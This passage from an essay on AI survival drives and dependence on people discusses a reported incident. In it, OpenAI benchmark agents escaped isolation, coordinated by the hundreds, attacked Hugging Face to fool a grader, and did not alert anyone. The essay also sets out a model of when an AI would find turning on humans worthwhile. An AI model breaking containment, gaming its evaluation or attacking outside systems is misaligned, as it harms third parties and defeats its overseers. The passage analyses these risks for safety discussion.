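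He may be right about what caring requires, but the four steps above concern behaviour. A guided missile follows an aeroplane without caring about it, and an AI that disabled its off switch to finish a task would be just as hard to switch off if it had no stake in its own existence. The practical question is whether AI systems without evolved drives ever act this way on a large scale. Since July 2026 there has been a real case to examine.

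### The Hugging Face break-in

That month, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

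The agents were surprisingly well organised. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents who received them often passed parts of the work to others. Agents could ask the group to hold off or veto a plan, though one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections. Two agents were taking part in a much more serious intrusion when one proposed emailing a real researcher to ask for data. The other vetoed this as social engineering, and the first obeyed.

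The motive was modest. Perhaps 30–40% of the tasks were impossible to solve in the way the instructions required, and agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to pass regardless. They had worked out how to get the right answers within hours, but they believed that a grader would check their methods and reject them. OpenAI was not running any such check. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to fool a grader that did not exist, and they hoped that Hugging Face's systems would contain information about it. METR looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

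| Reason for joining (an agent could have several) | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Useful infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

An AI model sorted the reasons and METR had little time to check its work, so the numbers are rough.

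#### No generations of selection

None of this required natural selection among the agents. They did not reproduce; their numbers grew because OpenAI started more of them. About 95% ran on the same unreleased research model, and less than three days passed between the first message on their main message board and the start of the attack. One agent near the end of its budget left its notes to another with the same task, which looks a little like inheritance, but the second agent already existed and would have run without the notes.

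Some habits spread by imitation. Two agents separately thought of setting up a mailbox for replies, and others copied the idea. One could call this cultural evolution on a very small scale. It made the group more efficient, but the agents' aim came from the test.

OpenAI had also erased earlier agents' messages once already, when it replaced the shared system they had overloaded with a fresh copy on July 6. New agents were communicating again two days later, without those messages to learn from. An evolving pest can return only if some of it survives an attempt to wipe it out, but this behaviour could return without any surviving messages because similar models met similar problems.

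Training may well have made the behaviour more likely. METR describes the research model as highly persistent, and one researcher said OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some situations. Developers select for such traits when they reward models for finishing hard tasks. This selection is breeding in the sense used in the dispute between Boudry and his critics, and humans controlled it.

#### What the agents did about their own survival

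Several agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their chances of passing, or end their runs, because the results might help the others. One was told to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Another, which still had a very large budget, concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

Worker bees evolved to die for the relatives in their hive because hives with self-sacrificing workers produced more hives. Kin selection during the incident cannot explain the agents' sacrifices in the same way, because no agent's sacrifice led to more copies of its model.

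This is good evidence for Boudry and Di Paolo's view that today's models have no instinct for survival. It also fits Russell's argument that survival matters only as far as it helps achieve a goal. But Boudry's inference that models without this instinct are safe looks much weaker. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some had ethical doubts, yet more than 90% of those already active on the board joined in. METR found at most six that considered alerting people, and none of them did.

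### Dependence as a restraint

The agents depended completely on people, since OpenAI paid for every minute of their computing time. This dependence helped end the attack. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven leading coordinators that METR identified. METR does not know why, but suspects that an outside process killed them. The next day, Hugging Face locked out the rest. Some agents noticed they had lost access and decided to wait for it to return.

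The agents' dependence had not stopped them from starting, however. It was also a slow check, and it worked only against the activity that people had found. OpenAI has said that agents compromised more of its own systems after July 13.

Richards and colleagues expected an AI's dependence on people to give it a reason to protect them. That can restrain only an AI that cares what happens to it later. The agents in July were trying to pass a test, and their runs would end afterward anyway, so losing their power supply a month later would not have mattered to them. A critic cannot easily argue both that AI has no interest in surviving and that its interest in surviving will lead it to protect people.

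For an AI that does plan far ahead, the restraint is real but temporary. Suppose that it can achieve a share s of its aims by cooperating with people. If it turned against them, it would achieve everything provided it could keep running without them, which has probability q, and nothing otherwise. It does better to turn against them only if

q > s

q is now close to zero, so even a small s is enough to keep the AI cooperative. As automated mines, power stations and chip factories raise q, an AI whose aims haven't changed may reach a point where cooperating no longer serves them best. Its earlier behaviour may give no sign of this. People could delay that point by raising s, which means giving the AI more of what it wants, or by keeping some essential part of the industry under human control.

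If Di Paolo's theory is right, the timing is worse, because machines would first become able to care about their own survival at about the time they stopped needing people. An industry that produced and repaired all its own parts, and broke down if it stopped doing so, would come much closer to organisational closure than any language model does.

Mutual dependence might make the union of people and AI that Rainey describes safer, but such dependence can end. Cells have kept their mitochondria for well over a billion years, yet in 2016 biologists reported that *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism from the gut of a chinchilla, had lost its mitochondria completely. It gets its energy by other means, and genes it picked up from bacteria took over the other essential job mitochondria had done.

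Butler thought in 1863 that machines would treat people well because they would need people, just as people treated horses well because they needed horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915. By 1960, after tractors and lorries had taken over their work, it had about 3 million, many of them kept for pleasure riding.
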